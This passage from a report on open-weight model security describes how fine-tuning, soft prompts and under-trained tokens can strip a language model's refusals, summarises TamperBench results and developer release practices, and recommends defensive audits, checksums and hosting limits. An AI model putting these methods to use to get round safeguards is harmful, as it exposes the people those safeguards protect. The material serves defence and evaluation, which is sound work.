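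Filtering could also create under-trained tokens. If developers build the tokenizer on unfiltered text and then remove one subject from the training data, technical terms from that subject may keep their own tokens but hardly ever appear in training. The same mismatch between tokenizer data and training data produced " SolidGoldMagikarp". The short embeddings of those tokens might reveal what the developers had removed. Developers can reduce this risk by building the tokenizer on the filtered data, though no study seems to have measured the size of the effect.

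### How developers test open models

Studies of tampering have used such different attacks and scores that their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* addresses this with a common set of attacks, defences and tests. Hossain and colleagues applied it to 21 open models, five of which had extra defences. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can seem successful while ruining the model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 59% to 18% when they maximised harmfulness alone.

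The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing it sounds. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards. In smaller experiments with models of 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the scores to 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone gives little protection.

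Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Tuning one defence reduced harmfulness in Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but against a much weaker attack. Defences can therefore stop an attacker who has little harmful data and gives up early, but an attacker with the weights can continue the attack.

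The mild effect of embedding-space inputs in *TamperBench* seems to conflict with the success rates near 100% in earlier studies. Some of those studies counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, or took the best of many attempts, whereas *TamperBench* also scores the quality of the answer. The lower results are consistent with the suspicion that soft prompts remove refusals more reliably than they produce useful answers. A weak search for inputs could also explain the results, as it did in the first tests of representation rerouting.

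*TamperBench* did not test models trained on filtered data, and its attacks do not include under-trained tokens. Adding these tokens would be easy, since existing detectors can list them for each model, but a fair comparison would also need the same requests with ordinary words in place of those tokens.

Developers report much less testing than researchers do. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. The October 2025 survey covers only what developers wrote, so some may have run tests without reporting them.

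OpenAI reported that its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. A strong test of this kind also gives some evidence about soft prompts, because fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much hidden ability as they do. It gives little evidence about under-trained tokens in hosted copies, where the concern is whether refusals hold for people who can only send text. A developer could pass the fine-tuning test and still release a model with under-trained tokens that weaken refusals on every host.

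Some developers are changing how they release models. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before opening access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. It says these tests should also cover other changes to the model, such as editing, pruning, merging and planted backdoors, but it does not list soft prompts or under-trained tokens. It also tells developers to repeat affected tests after important changes to the training data or architecture. A new tokenizer should count as such a change.

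A staged release is especially useful for fixing faults in the vocabulary. While the developer controls every copy, it can retrain the embeddings or change the tokenizer for all users at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, developers can't guarantee that anyone will adopt a fix.

Release practices still vary between companies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that a company can publish a model with minimal evaluation even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk from successive releases can accumulate. If each developer dismisses input attacks because the previous model was equally vulnerable, none of them accounts for the risk they have created together.

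### Checks that a developer can make

Developers can audit the vocabulary by testing a shortlist of suspicious tokens during small training runs, when the tokenizer is still easy to change, and then testing every token in the finished model. They should also compare the model's responses to harmful requests with and without each token that fails, to see which ones weaken refusal. The same audit is worth running on any guard model they release. Auditing will not find most harmful combinations of ordinary tokens, and it does not protect against soft prompts.

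**Developers can retrain or remove unused rows.** If a token is rare but legitimate, they can add text containing it to the training data. If nobody needs it, they can build a new tokenizer without it before the main training run. In a finished model, replacing the token's ID is safer than deleting its merge rule. Developers should repeat the refusal test after any repair. Removing spare rows also leaves fewer convenient places to hide a vector, but anyone who redistributes the model can still overwrite another row or add one.

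**Developers can test with embedding-space inputs and controls.** They can test refusals with a universal perturbation, and should also test harmless requests and check whether the answers are correct. Tests of unlearning need the controls against answer-forcing and a comparison model in which knowledge has been deliberately hidden. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, a matched pair on which researchers can try such a test, but a developer would still need comparison models similar to its own. Developers should report how much computation the search used and whether the vectors had a size limit. A failed search does not prove that a stronger one would fail, and testing does not make the model safer.

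Developers should publish checksums for the tokenizer, the embeddings and the other weights, so that a company can verify that its copy is the original before hosting it. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through several stages of modification and redistribution, any of which could introduce harmful behaviour. The checksums should come from the developer's own site, since someone who alters a model can also alter a checksum published beside it. A matching checksum doesn't show that the original was sound. Checksums are also of limited use for legitimate variants, because fine-tuning or storing the weights at lower precision changes the files. A row-by-row comparison of the embeddings is more informative for those variants.

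A public service should normally accept text rather than raw vectors, run the tokenizer itself and treat special markers in users' messages as plain characters. If customers need to supply soft prompts, the operator can limit this to approved accounts and check the model's answers. Refusing raw vectors closes the direct route for embedding-space inputs on that server, but users can still type under-trained tokens or upload images that an encoder turns into unusual vectors. The restriction also has no effect on copies that people run themselves.
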